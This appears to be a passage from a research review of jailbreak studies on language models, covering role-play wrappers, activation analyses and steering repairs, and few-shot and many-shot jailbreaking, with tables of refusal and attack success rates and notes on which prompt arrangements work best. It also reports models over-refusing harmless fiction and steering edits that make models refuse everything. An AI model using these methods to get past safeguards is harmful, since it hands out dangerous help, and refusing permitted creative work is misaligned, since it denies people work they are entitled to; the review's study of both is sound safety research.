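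Those figures don't measure lost refusals, because some of the questions are harmless without the persona. One asks which tactics can disrupt businesses that damage the environment. A model can answer that with boycotts and complaints to regulators, but the question means something else when the user has told the model to speak as a violent extremist. A test of whether refusal carries over has to use requests that are harmful on their own and keep them fixed while changing how they are presented.

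### Taking a wrapper apart

In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) took 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public benchmark, and 400 from HarmBench, and wrote a harmless counterpart to each with the same topic, grammatical form and requested output. They also wrote four role-play wrappers, which cast the model as a threat analyst, a military intelligence officer, a security tester in an exercise, or a historian of security breaches. Each wrapper has a persona, a scenario that introduces the request, and closing instructions on the task, rules and answer format.

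The study tested four open models. The refusal rates below are averages over the four wrappers. The last column shows the share of refusals of plain requests that disappeared when the wrappers were added, calculated from the study's counts of individual requests.

| Model | Benchmark | Refusal, plain | Refusal, role-play | Plain refusals lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 87.9% | 5.9% | 94% |
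| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 54.2% | 10.4% | 85% |
| Gemma 2 9B | AdvBench | 52.7% | 4.2% | 94% |
| Gemma 2 9B | HarmBench | 41.0% | 5.9% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | AdvBench | 96.5% | 5.7% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | HarmBench | 49.5% | 4.8% | 92% |
| Qwen3 14B | AdvBench | 99.4% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Qwen3 14B | HarmBench | 69.8% | 0.0% | 100% |

Refusal rates fell from 41.0–99.4% to 0–10.4%. No model resisted any wrapper well. The historical wrapper was usually the least effective, but it still removed at least 69% of refusals on every model and benchmark. The last column slightly overstates the generalization gap because it also counts responses that neither refused nor helped.

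Two flaws make these figures less exact than they look. First, the scoring for three of the models relied on matching phrases, and it seems to have missed many of Gemma's refusals. In a later round, where a language model judged the responses to 257 AdvBench requests, Gemma refused 98.8% of the plain requests, compared with 52.7% earlier. Second, the plain requests came with a system message telling the model to be a helpful assistant, while the wrapped ones had none. Only Gemma received both kinds of request without a system message, because its format doesn't allow one.

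The later round removed the second flaw by treating the system message the same way throughout. It also tested all eight combinations of persona, scenario and closing instructions. These are the averages for Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 over both benchmarks and all four wrappers:

| Parts of the wrapper present | Harmful compliance | Refusal | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% | 8.1% |
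| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% | 9.0% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% | 16.7% |
| Closing instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% | 9.0% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% | 25.8% |
| Persona and closing instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% | 8.8% |
| Scenario and closing instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% | 15.4% |

The full wrapper still cut refusal from 78.0% to 4.4%, so the missing system message can't explain the drop. Lost refusals and harmful answers need separate counts, as the last column shows. A persona with a scenario removes as many refusals as a scenario with closing instructions, but harmful compliance is 15 percentage points lower because more of the responses are neither refusals nor harmful answers.

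A scenario and closing instructions raise harmful compliance far more together than their separate effects would predict. A scenario alone adds 5.4 points and closing instructions alone add 12.5. If those effects simply added up, harmful compliance with both would be 31.8%, but it was 65.8%. With Qwen3 included and no persona present, adding the scenario to the closing instructions raised harmful compliance by 38.4 points, and adding the closing instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7. Adding a persona to both raised it by another 12.4 points.

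Chowdhury and colleagues measure this interaction by subtracting the scenario's effect without closing instructions from its effect with them. The result is +35.0 points without a persona and −9.2 with one. The sign may reverse because, with a persona, either the scenario or the closing instructions alone already brings compliance to about half, leaving less room for the combination to add anything.

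A developer who tested personas alone would have found an increase of under four points and concluded that the models were safe against role-play. The pattern fits Wei and colleagues' idea of competing objectives fairly well, since the closing instructions describe a good answer and the scenario gives a reason to write one. But each part is a whole block of text, so the experiment can't show which phrases matter.

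The interaction also depends on how accurate the judge's labels are. The judge marked 9,302 of the 58,496 responses as uncertain and counted 8,001 of those as harmful compliance. If every uncertain or "neither" label were wrong in the least favourable direction, the increases of 38.4 and 53.7 points would shrink to 9.9 and 17.9, and the 35-point interaction could disappear or change sign. Errors that consistent are unlikely, but Chowdhury and colleagues did not have people check a representative sample of the labels.

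I would worry more about the harmless counterparts.

In later tests with the military and security-exercise wrappers, the judge found harmful content in 20% to 43% of the answers to harmless requests. Chowdhury and colleagues can't tell whether the judge was mistaken or the wrappers, which ask for material about attacks, draw out harmful content whatever the request is. If the wrappers are responsible, some of the harmful compliance in the table is a response to the wrapper rather than to the request inside it.

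### Where the difference between harmful and harmless fades

Chowdhury and colleagues then looked at what happens inside the models before they start to answer. They recorded the residual stream at the request and at the few formatting tokens that open the assistant's turn, which come right before the answer.

At each place they took the difference between the average vectors for the harmful requests and for their harmless counterparts. Call this contrast r when the requests are plain and δ when they are in a wrapper. The score is the share of the plain contrast that survives in the wrapper, by the same formula that Oppong and colleagues used to compare languages:

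ρ = (δ · r) ÷ (r · r).

Chowdhury and colleagues calculated the scores separately for requests that lost their refusal in the wrapper and requests that kept it. Qwen3 kept no refusals at all, so the comparison covers the other three models. These are the ranges for AdvBench in the last quarter of the layers:

| Requests | Score at the request | Score where the answer begins |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal lost in the wrapper | 0.75–0.80 | 0.09–0.14 |
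| Refusal kept in the wrapper | 0.74–0.83 | 0.26–0.30 |

At the request, the models distinguish harmful from harmless about as strongly whether or not they go on to refuse, but at the start of the answer the distinction is weaker when the refusal is lost. The pattern was the same on HarmBench, with values of 0.79–0.85 at the request. At the start of the answer, they were 0.17–0.25 when the refusal was lost and 0.35–0.40 when it was kept. Some of the groups with kept refusals were very small, such as four requests for Llama in the threat-analyst wrapper. The difference remained when Chowdhury and colleagues used one shared r for both groups and left out the wrappers with few kept refusals.

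The score ρ is the ratio of the two contrasts' lengths multiplied by the cosine of the angle between them, so it can be low because the contrast has shrunk or because its direction has changed. For Llama on AdvBench, the contrast at the request kept 99% of its length and had a cosine of 0.81. Where the answer begins, it kept 29% of its length and had a cosine of 0.47. Shrinkage distinguishes lost refusals from kept ones more reliably than change in direction does. The contrast had shrunk more when the refusal was lost in all 20 comparisons, and its direction had changed more in 13 of them.

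Chowdhury and colleagues call this safety-relay attenuation, meaning that the distinction between harmful and harmless weakens between the request and the answer. This fits earlier evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal along separate directions. However, some of the pattern would appear whatever the wrapper did, because these models process text from left to right. The closing instructions, which come after the request, can't change the vectors at the request, so the strong scores there are evidence only about the persona and the scenario, which come before it.

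There is also a reason to expect weak scores at the start of the answer. The model is about to refuse one request in a plain pair and answer the other, but when a wrapper has removed the refusal, it is usually about to answer both. Any contrast between the two requests that reflects the coming decision should therefore shrink, regardless of how the wrapper changed that decision.

Models' reasoning also suggests that they recognize the harm. Chowdhury and colleagues cite *Knowing-but-doing*, in which Qin and colleagues (2026) observed models in role-plays complying with harmful requests even after acknowledging the safety risk in their own reasoning. OpenAI's o1 models sometimes did the same with past-tense requests. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3 14B still complied with 91.1% of the wrapped AdvBench requests and 87.9% of the HarmBench ones. If models already notice the risk, making them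 better at noticing it will do little to prevent compliance in role-play unless that recognition also has more influence on their answers.

### Restoring refusal from inside

Chowdhury and colleagues tested whether the state at the start of the answer affects refusal by editing that state. Their "repair" adds the missing part of the contrast, r − δ, to the residual stream at those last few tokens without changing the prompt. With the repair at its best settings, Llama refused 100% of the requests that wrapping had stopped it from refusing, in all four wrappers and on both benchmarks. Gemma refused between 75.7% and 100%, and Qwen2.5 between 71.1% and 100%. In Qwen3, the repair raised refusal by 99.2 points in the security-exercise wrapper and by 0.2 points in the military one. Removing the contrast from plain requests left up to 96.8% of them without a refusal.

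These results show that the edited states can control refusal. The percentages are biased upward, though, because the same requests were used to build and test the edit, and each figure is the best result from many combinations of layer and strength.

Chowdhury and colleagues built a second set of edits from one group of requests and tested it on another. To counteract the scenario, they subtracted the model's average state with the scenario from its average state without it, then added a multiple of the difference to the model's state on prompts that contained a scenario and closing instructions. Harmful compliance fell by 54.5 points in Llama, 71.7 in Gemma, 36.5 in Qwen2.5 and 13.2 in Qwen3. The test was not fully independent, because earlier analyses of Llama had used 230 of its 258 requests. When the prompt also included a persona, the edit reduced compliance by 68.1 points in Gemma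 but had no useful effect in Qwen3.

The same edit raised refusal of harmless requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. Llama's figure is an average, and the results differed sharply between two neighbouring layers. At the earlier layer, harmful compliance fell by 31.0 points in the military wrapper and 24.8 in the security exercise, while refusal of harmless requests rose by about one point. At the next layer, harmful compliance fell by 91.1 and 70.9 points, but refusal of harmless requests rose by more than 65 points in both wrappers. The edits that restored refusal most completely did so largely by making the models refuse everything.

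Chowdhury and colleagues also used activation patching on the security-exercise wrapper to find which parts of Llama carry these effects. The scenario's effect depends most on three attention heads in one layer. Replacing their outputs with those from a prompt without the scenario reduced harmful compliance by 56.2 points. For the closing instructions, the largest effect came from an earlier feed-forward layer (33.3 points), followed by a different group of three heads (29.5 points).

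Replacing the scenario heads barely changed refusal of harmless requests, but this is weak evidence that the edit repaired refusal selectively, which the broader edits failed to do. Only 14.3% of Llama's answers to those harmless requests were useful before the edit, and 57.4% were repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant, so there was little good behaviour to damage.

These heads don't form a complete circuit. When Chowdhury and colleagues inserted the scenario heads' outputs into a prompt without a scenario, harmful compliance rose by only 20.5 points. They also tested whether the heads distinguish instructions to carry something out from instructions to analyse it. Swapping outputs between the two kinds of instruction had a large effect, but so did some swaps between two wordings of the instruction to analyse. In a further test, they found no sign that the feed-forward layer works through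 the second group of heads.

It is uncertain how far the behavioural result extends, because the four main models have between 7 and 14 billion weights and Chowdhury and colleagues wrote the wrappers themselves. On AdvBench requests in the security-exercise wrapper, Llama 3.1 70B still refused 64.8%, compared with 8.5% for the 8B version. Program-generated role-play prompts, with three tries per request, succeeded on 46% to 62% of requests to the smaller models. OpenAI's tests had already found that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 largely resisted older role-play prompts. The near-total loss of refusal is therefore a finding about small open models and these particular wrappers, and does not hold for every model or role-play prompt.

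### Leaving the default character

Personas alone added little in Chowdhury and colleagues' experiment, but they were all respectable professionals. Shah and colleagues used characters likely to want what the harmful request asked for. Lu and colleagues propose a different explanation for why refusal fails with such characters, which is that training after pretraining teaches a model to play one character, the helpful assistant, and a persona moves it away from that character.

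To measure the distance, they had each model answer 240 questions in the voice of 275 characters, from consultants and reviewers to ghosts and bards. They averaged the residual stream over each character's answers. They then subtracted the average over all the characters from the average for the ordinary assistant, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis.

They then asked models to adopt a character and answer an unrelated question, followed by a harmful one. The farther the first answer lay from the assistant's end of the axis, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Models near the assistant's end very rarely gave harmful answers. Distance doesn't explain all of the variation, however. An angel and a demon lie about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

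Lu and colleagues also limited how far a model could move. Where v is the axis and τ is the lowest value they allow along it, they replace the residual-stream vector h with

h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0).

The method raises any vector below the limit to the limit and leaves the others unchanged. In Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, this cut harmful responses to the persona prompts by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. None of those tests measures role-play, the ability that such a limit seems most likely to damage.

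In a related experiment, pushing models towards the assistant's end mostly led them to answer the question harmlessly, and refusals rose only slightly. This is better than the blanket refusals that Chowdhury and colleagues' edits caused in Gemma. The questions may partly explain this result, since a model can only give a harmless answer where one exists.

### Role-play that deserves an answer

If safety training generalized with no gap between plain requests and role-play, a model would refuse in role-play every request that it refuses in plain form. For some requests, that would be a fault. A model should not write a threat for a user to send to a neighbour, but a novelist may need the same threat as dialogue for a kidnapper. Actors, teachers and game designers also have ordinary reasons to ask for speech that a model should not produce in its own voice or for use on a real person.

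Models already struggle to play immoral characters. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) tested how well they portray characters across the moral range and found that they consistently played villains worse than good characters. They had the most trouble with deceit, manipulation and selfishness. *RoleCDE* (2026) put role-playing models in dilemmas where the character's values conflict with ordinary morality, and they tended to choose the moral option even when their instructions made the role explicit.

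These findings seem at odds with the collapse of refusal in Chowdhury and colleagues' wrappers. The tests differ, but together the results suggest that safety training can shape how a character behaves without restricting the information the character gives out. A model may fail to write a convincing liar yet explain an attack to a make-believe intelligence officer, even though explaining the attack is more dangerous.

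Newer models also refuse harmless fiction. In *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tests AI tools on designing interactive stories, Anthropic's Fable 5 refused four harmless creative prompts as cyber misuse across several attempts. OpenAI's GPT image 2 refused to draw a map for an escape from a mental hospital. Across the benchmark, models accepted some refused prompts on a second try, and others only after the testers added that the content was fictitious. That context was true and relevant, and the models were right to respond to it.

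*DeflectBench* (2026) asks models for fallacious arguments about 80 claims under seven framings. The average refusal rate ranged only from 19.3% to 30.3% across claims, but it varied sharply across framings. When the prompt asked the model to act as a coach, no model refused more than 0.6% of the time. *DeflectBench* takes this as evidence that refusal depends on surface features. A lower rate is defensible for a coach, who may be openly demonstrating a fallacy to teach people to spot it. But the rate was near zero for every model, however controversial the claim, which suggests that models are responding to the coaching cue alone rather than to relevant context.

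Roles can make models safer too. *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment* (2026) gave models social roles, such as a mother or a judge, and reduced DeepSeek-V3's unsafe outputs on WildJailbreak from 81.4% to 3.6%. The method also uses critics with their own roles to revise the answers, so the model's role doesn't account for the whole drop. A model that completely ignored its role would avoid the risk of role-play but would also lose this safety benefit.

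A fairer standard would require the same refusal only when the answer could cause harm outside the story. Working instructions for an attack are just as useful to a reader when a fictional officer recites them, whereas a villain's boast usually harms nobody. Chowdhury and colleagues' judge applied a similar rule, counting a simulation or a third-person account as harmful compliance if it contained usable help. Training on wrapped prompts would need to make the same distinction, with requests for villains' speeches among the examples to answer and requests for usable instructions among those to refuse.

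## What do a few examples of compliance teach a model?

Demonstrations usually appear as earlier turns of the same conversation. Unlike a role-play prompt, they contain no instruction about who the model should be, so the model has to infer what they have in common. Language models are good at this. Given three reviews labelled positive or negative, a model will usually label a fourth correctly, with no change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it works for harmful patterns as well as useful ones.

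A model could learn several different things from one example of compliance. Suppose a user asks how to break into a neighbour's shed and the assistant explains how. The model might infer that the assistant answers every request in this conversation, that it answers harmful requests in particular, or that it is a character who doesn't object to burglary. Or it might learn only a format, such as a cheerful first sentence followed by a numbered list. If the model learns that the assistant always answers, harmless examples should weaken refusal as much as harmful ones. If it learns only the format, it should still refuse harmful requests, but in that format.

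### Early results with harmful requests

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, showed that a handful of harmful demonstrations could be enough. (The lead author is Zeming Wei, not the Wei who proposed competing objectives and mismatched generalization.) The demonstrations didn't have to concern the same topic as the final request. These are the attack success rates on AdvBench:

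| Harmful demonstrations | Vicuna 7B | Llama 2 7B | Qwen 7B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 8% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 5 | 45% | 12% | 43% | 1% |
| 10 | 87% | 58% | 50% | 46% |
| 15 | 89% | – | 55% | 79% |
| 20 | – | – | – | 81% |

The gaps mark prompts that were too long for the smaller models. Five demonstrations had little effect on GPT-4, but with twenty it answered most of the requests. The demonstrations and the requests both came from AdvBench, which may have helped. On HarmBench, the share of requests GPT-4 answered rose from 11% to 65%, so the effect doesn't depend on that overlap.

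Example refusals had the opposite effect, and one or two were often enough. Against an attack in which a second model repeatedly rewrites the request, two example refusals cut the success rate on GPT-4 from 20% to 2%, but on Vicuna only from 59% to 48%. Zeming Wei and colleagues then combined the two kinds of example on Vicuna, with the refusals first. Two refusals almost completely cancelled the effect of one harmful demonstration, but with ten harmful demonstrations they only lowered the success rate from 87% to 56%.

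To explain why refusals needed fewer examples, they treat a model as a mixture of a harmful way of answering, with weight λ, and a safe way, with weight 1 − λ. Each harmful demonstration fits the harmful way better and shifts the mixture towards it. The number of demonstrations sufficient to bring the model within ε of fully harmful behaviour is

k ≥ (ln 2 + ln(1/λ) + ln(1/ε)) ÷ Δ,

where Δ measures how clearly one example distinguishes the two ways of answering. For example refusals, 1 − λ replaces λ. If λ is 0.01, ε is 0.1 and Δ is 1, the bound is 7.6 for harmful demonstrations and 3.0 for refusals. Safety training makes λ small, so a few refusals only confirm what the model already tends to do.

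This theory also implies that if both ways of answering give the same reply to a harmless question, an example of that reply should teach the model nothing about which one to use. Zeming Wei and colleagues couldn't test this, because all their examples contained harmful requests.

### Separating harm from compliance

Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, put harmless and harmful demonstrations in the same prompt. The assistant complies in both, so varying the mix can separate a general lesson about compliance from a lesson about harmful requests. They compare three hypotheses about the probability P that a model complies with a final harmful request after N_b harmless and N_h harmful demonstrations:

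- **Total count:** P = f(N_b + N_h). Any example of compliance counts equally.
- **Harmful count:** P = f(N_h). Harmless examples make no difference, because the model already answers harmless requests.
- **Joint count:** P = f(N_b, N_h). Both matter, and harmless examples can either raise harmful compliance (amplification) or lower it (dilution).

The harmless requests in the demonstrations came from general conversations, and the harmful ones came from a public collection of red-teaming prompts. A version of GPT-OSS-20B with its refusals removed answered both. Dai and Patel tested four models on 1,404 harmful requests from HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and WildGuard's test set, running each request twice with different demonstrations. The WildGuard classifier checked only whether the model refused, so useless or evasive answers count as compliance. This partly explains why Llama 3.1 8B had a compliance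 rate of 33.8% even without demonstrations.

A test of the total-count hypothesis kept the number of demonstrations fixed, at values from 4 to 128, and varied the harmful share from none to all. If only the total matters, compliance should stay level. In Llama, Olmo 3.1 32B and Gemma 4 31B, compliance changed significantly at every total, generally rising with the harmful share, so these models had not simply learned that the assistant always complies.

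Dai and Patel also reject the hypothesis for GPT-OSS-20B, but the evidence for that model is weak. Its compliance stayed low whatever the prompt contained. When the harmless requests were rewrites of the harmful ones with the same sentence structure, the mix of harmful and harmless requests had no significant effect on compliance at any total number of examples.

To separate the other two hypotheses, they fixed the number of harmful demonstrations at 8, 16 or 32, added harmless ones, and fitted a logistic model:

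log(P ÷ (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁ log(N_h + 1) + β₂ log(N_b + 1).

The left side is the log odds of compliance. The coefficient β₂ gives the effect of harmless demonstrations with the number of harmful ones held fixed. A positive value means amplification, a negative value means dilution, and a value near zero fits the harmful-count hypothesis.

| Model | Compliance without demonstrations | β₂ | Effect of harmless demonstrations |
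|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.8% | −0.18 | Dilution |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22.4% | −0.20 | Dilution |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3% | +0.03 | Slight amplification |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 15.7% | −0.01 | Not significant |

These coefficients apply to the odds of compliance, not to percentage points. If harmful demonstrations alone bring Llama's compliance to 50%, adding 32 harmless ones multiplies the odds by 33 to the power −0.18, or about 0.53, and compliance falls to 35%. For Gemma it would fall to 33%. The same addition would raise GPT-OSS-20B's compliance from 10% to about 11%, which is too small a change to matter much in practice.

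The dilution in Llama and Gemma contradicts both the harmful-count hypothesis and the prediction that harmless exchanges teach nothing. Dai and Patel suggest that harmless examples reinforce the persona of a helpful and harmless assistant. With 16 harmful and 48 harmless demonstrations, Llama complied 10.5 points less often than with no demonstrations, so something in the prompt was making it refuse more. The simpler explanation, that the harmful examples get lost in a longer prompt, doesn't account for this, because it should lower compliance no further than its starting level.

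Dilution in Llama need not involve a persona, since a long conversation of any kind might make the model more cautious. The experiment has no control that replaces the harmless demonstrations with neutral text of the same length. Dai and Patel also took harmless requests from two other sources, the rewrites and a set of questions that only sound dangerous. Compliance in Llama, Olmo and Gemma still rose with the harmful share, so these models respond to the harm in the demonstrated request and not just to its topic or wording. But these checks repeat the total-count test and don't give new values of β₂, so the evidence for dilution comes only from the general conversations.

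### What changes during training

The most interesting result for safety training comes from Olmo 32B, which Dai and Patel tested after SFT, again after DPO and again after RL. After SFT, β₂ was +0.09, a clear amplification that would raise compliance from 50% to about 58% with 32 harmless demonstrations. After DPO it was −0.01 and no longer significant, and it stayed there after RL.

After SFT, Olmo was more willing to help with a harmful request when the conversation already contained many examples of harmless help. This suggests that the model had learned to refuse partly by being less cooperative in general, so a prompt that made it more cooperative also weakened its refusals. After DPO, harmless examples no longer had this effect, as we would expect if the model had learned to treat harmful requests separately. Testing the model only on plain requests, without these examples, would not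 reveal this difference.

An overall increase in refusals doesn't explain the change. Ettinger and colleagues report that the 32B model's average safety score fell from 92.1 after SFT to 88.9 after DPO and ended at 89.5. Latif and colleagues tested the 7B Instruct model on AILuminate, another safety benchmark, and found that unsafe answers rose from 4.8% after SFT to 9.8% after the last stage. Olmo therefore lost an unwanted link between helping with harmless requests and helping with harmful ones, even though it did slightly worse on ordinary safety tests.

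Whether preference optimization itself caused the change is less certain, because Olmo's developers changed the data at the same stage. By their counts, safety prompts made up about 5% of the SFT data for the Instruct models and 10% of the DPO data. They also added 10,000 multi-turn conversations to the DPO data. In half of these, earlier turns contain related questions or paraphrases with answers, and the preferred and rejected responses differ only in the last turn. These conversations resemble a prompt with demonstrations, so practice at judging the last turn on its own merits could have produced the change under any training objective.

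A cleaner comparison would train the same model with each objective on the same data, and *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) comes fairly close. It trained base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B with either SFT or ORPO, a preference method that needs no separate SFT stage. The attack success rate on WildJailbreak was 47.8% after SFT and 21.8% after ORPO for Llama, 44.2% and 3.4% for Gemma, and 35.3% and 18.8% for Qwen. The ORPO models also refused fewer of the harmless prompts in XSTest, so they weren't refusing everything.

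This result from three model families supports the idea that preference training teaches models to better distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. But the ORPO models trained on 11,179 prompts from a safety dataset, while the SFT models trained on only 4,000, along with 16,000 ordinary prompts. Nguyen and colleagues also didn't test demonstrations, so the finding that harmless examples stop weakening refusal after preference optimization has still been shown in only one size of Olmo. Even if it holds elsewhere, it can't explain why harmless examples strengthen refusal in Llama and Gemma, since they had no such effect at any stage of Olmo's training.

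### Order

Dai and Patel's tests show that the order of demonstrations matters, although all three of their hypotheses assume that only the numbers do. With 32 harmless and 32 harmful demonstrations, compliance was highest when the harmful ones came last, right before the request. Moving them to the beginning lowered compliance by about 35 points in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in Olmo. Placing them in the middle lowered it about as much, so compliance depends on whether any harmful examples are near the request. In GPT-OSS-20B, compliance varied by only a point or two.

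The order of the demonstrations can determine whether they work at all. With 16 harmful and 48 harmless demonstrations, Gemma complied with 51.1% of the requests when the harmful examples came last, and with between 22% and 32% in the other arrangements. With no demonstrations, it complied with 22.4%.

The order of the demonstrations also affects how to interpret the coefficients. The main experiments always put the harmless demonstrations first, where they had the least influence, so the dilution in Llama and Gemma might well have been stronger with the order reversed. Similarly, the example refusals in Zeming Wei and colleagues' test on Vicuna came before the harmful demonstrations, and might well have had more effect after them. Wei and colleagues suggest putting refusals after the existing conversation instead, and the results on order give good reason to expect that to work better.

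### Copying the format while refusing

Dai and Patel tested whether models learn compliance or only its outward form by giving every demonstrated answer the same opening, which was a neutral label in one version and an agreeable phrase in another. They then checked whether the model copied the opening when it answered the harmful request and when it refused.

Llama copied the neutral label in 86.9% of its refusals. It copied the agreeable phrase in 51.5% of them, offering to help before it declined. Its rate of copying the neutral label stayed between 86% and 92% as the harmful share changed, while its compliance went from 10.5 points below the starting level to 17 points above it. Llama seems to learn the format more or less independently of whether it complies.

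Llama often refused even after writing an enthusiastic opening, which complicates the pretraining explanation for why such openings worked on GPT-4. If pretraining fully explained the effect, a model would rarely refuse after writing one. Demonstrations that included the opening still raised compliance by 9 to 16 points in Llama and Olmo compared with demonstrations that didn't.

Gemma, by contrast, copied the agreeable phrase in 52.1% of its compliant answers and in 0.1% of its refusals. Dai and Patel conclude that refusal in Gemma overrides whatever the demonstrations taught the model about how an answer should look. GPT-OSS-20B also kept to a standard refusal message.

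The override is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the contrast with Llama suggests. Gemma copied the neutral label in only 0.3% to 2.9% of all its responses, so there was almost no copying for a refusal to suppress. The remaining evidence is the agreeable phrase, which a model could omit from a refusal simply to avoid contradicting itself. A fairer test would use a format that Gemma does copy and that suits refusal as well as compliance, such as a particular sign-off or a reply in two short paragraphs.

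The agreeable phrase also lowered Gemma's compliance by 19 to 23 points, the reverse of its effect on Llama and Olmo. Dai and Patel speculate that Gemma learned to treat the phrase as a warning sign, or that the phrase disrupts the way Gemma normally writes a compliant answer. If the first explanation is right, Gemma is resisting a familiar feature of attacks, much as models in other tests resisted the forms of attack that developers already knew about.

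### Examples next to a safety prompt

Developers often add a system prompt that tells the model to behave safely, and many also include a few examples of good answers. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how the two interact. One system prompt told the model that it was a safe, helpful and harmless assistant (a role), and the other told it to give helpful, accurate and safe responses (a task). They added three examples to each prompt, either ordinary questions with answers or harmful requests with refusals, so no example showed a model complying with a harmful request.

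They then put AdvBench requests to the models in six kinds of jailbreak wrapper. The table gives the share of safe responses with each system prompt alone, followed by the change in percentage points after adding examples:

| Model | Role prompt | + harmless answers | + refusals | Task prompt | + harmless answers | + refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu 7B | 94.9% | +4.3 | +3.9 | 96.0% | −1.9 | −3.4 |
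| Qwen3 8B | 98.8% | +1.0 | −1.9 | 93.1% | +4.7 | −10.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 95.5% | −0.4 | +2.2 | 92.7% | −9.7 | +0.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 94.6% | +0.6 | +4.5 | 96.5% | −21.2 | −13.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning on | 90.8% | −5.0 | −13.2 | 77.4% | −4.9 | −15.9 |

Yanshu Wang and colleagues conclude that examples help role prompts and weaken task prompts. Harmless examples raised safety by up to 4.3 points under the role prompt and lowered it by up to 21.2 points under the task prompt. The evidence that examples weaken task prompts is fairly convincing, but the benefit to role prompts mostly disappears when both averages include the same models. The paper reports an average gain of about 2 points under the role prompt for each kind of example, but that figure leaves out the reasoning model, which the task prompt averages include. Over all five rows, the average changes for the two kinds of example are +0.1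 and −0.9 points under the role prompt, compared with −6.6 and −8.7 under the task prompt. Across all four benchmarks, the average changes under the role prompt are slightly below zero.

Their explanation is that examples reinforce a role but draw attention away from a task. They didn't measure attention, and both instructions come at the start of the prompt, so three extra exchanges should distract from a role about as much as from a task. They also tested only one wording of each system prompt, and both prompts tell the model to refuse harmful requests, so the difference may come from the particular wording.

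The most surprising result in the table is that three example refusals lowered Qwen 7B's safety by 13.6 points under the task prompt. In Zeming Wei and colleagues' tests, one or two refusals made every model safer or left its safety unchanged. Yanshu Wang and colleagues didn't test the examples without a system prompt, so their results don't show whether the examples reduced safety by themselves or only by interfering with the instruction. Examples of harmless answers are no more dependable. They made Llama 3.1 refuse more often in Dai and Patel's experiments, but in this table they lowered Llama 2's safety by 9.7 points under the task prompt. A developer who adds three friendly examples to a system prompt, perhaps to set the tone, can't assume that the model's refusal rate will stay the same.

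## Does refusal survive hundreds of examples?

A prompt can hold far more than twenty demonstrations. During 2023, the longest context windows (the amount of text a model can read at once) grew from about 4,000 tokens, roughly a long essay, to 10 million. If each added example of compliance weakens refusal further, safety training may protect a model only up to some number of examples. The important questions are then how large that number is and whether more training can remove the limit or only raise it.

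### From one demonstration to 205

Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, had a model with no safety training write thousands of harmful questions and answers. They arranged these in random order as a made-up conversation, added a new harmful request at the end, and sent the whole text to Claude 2.0. A classifier with about 98% accuracy on 2,000 hand-labelled examples decided which responses were harmful. These are the shares of harmful responses for four kinds of request:

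| Demonstrations | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

Anil and colleagues summarize their results as no effect with five demonstrations and consistent success with 256. "Consistent" is too strong, since after 205 demonstrations, or nearly 70,000 tokens, Claude gave harmful responses to only 39% of the violent and hateful requests. But the rates were still rising in every category. A developer who had tested Claude with eight demonstrations would have seen almost none of the problem.

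Models readily copy a bad pattern from demonstrations. When the demonstrations answered yes-or-no questions the way a psychopath would, Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B all did the same nearly every time after about 128 examples. When the demonstrations answered ordinary questions with insults, Claude insulted the user more than half the time after about eight examples and over 90% of the time after 256. Neither test contains a request that a model should refuse, so these results are weaker evidence about refusal.

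### A power law

Success rates hide small changes. In the table, one demonstration and eight look almost the same. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the probability that the model gives to a harmful answer written in advance, which can rise long before the model starts producing such answers. The negative logarithm of this probability is zero when the model is certain to give the answer, and it grows as the answer becomes less likely. With n demonstrations, its average followed

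−log P(harmful answer) = C·n^(−α) + K.

C sets the starting level, the exponent α sets how fast the value falls as demonstrations are added, and K is the floor it cannot fall below. When K is zero, C is the value after one demonstration, and the formula gives a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes. C determines the line's intercept and α determines its slope.

Suppose that a model starts to comply once the value falls to some level L. If K is zero, the number of demonstrations needed is

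n = (C/L)^(1/α).

In an invented case where α is 0.1 and C is 1.5 times L, the model complies after 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, demonstrations. The table shows what happens if training changes one of the two quantities. The token counts assume 340 tokens per demonstration, about the average in Anil and colleagues' longest prompts.

| Effect of training | Demonstrations needed | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 20,000 |
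| C rises by 20% | 357 | 120,000 |
| α halves | 3,325 | 1.1 million |

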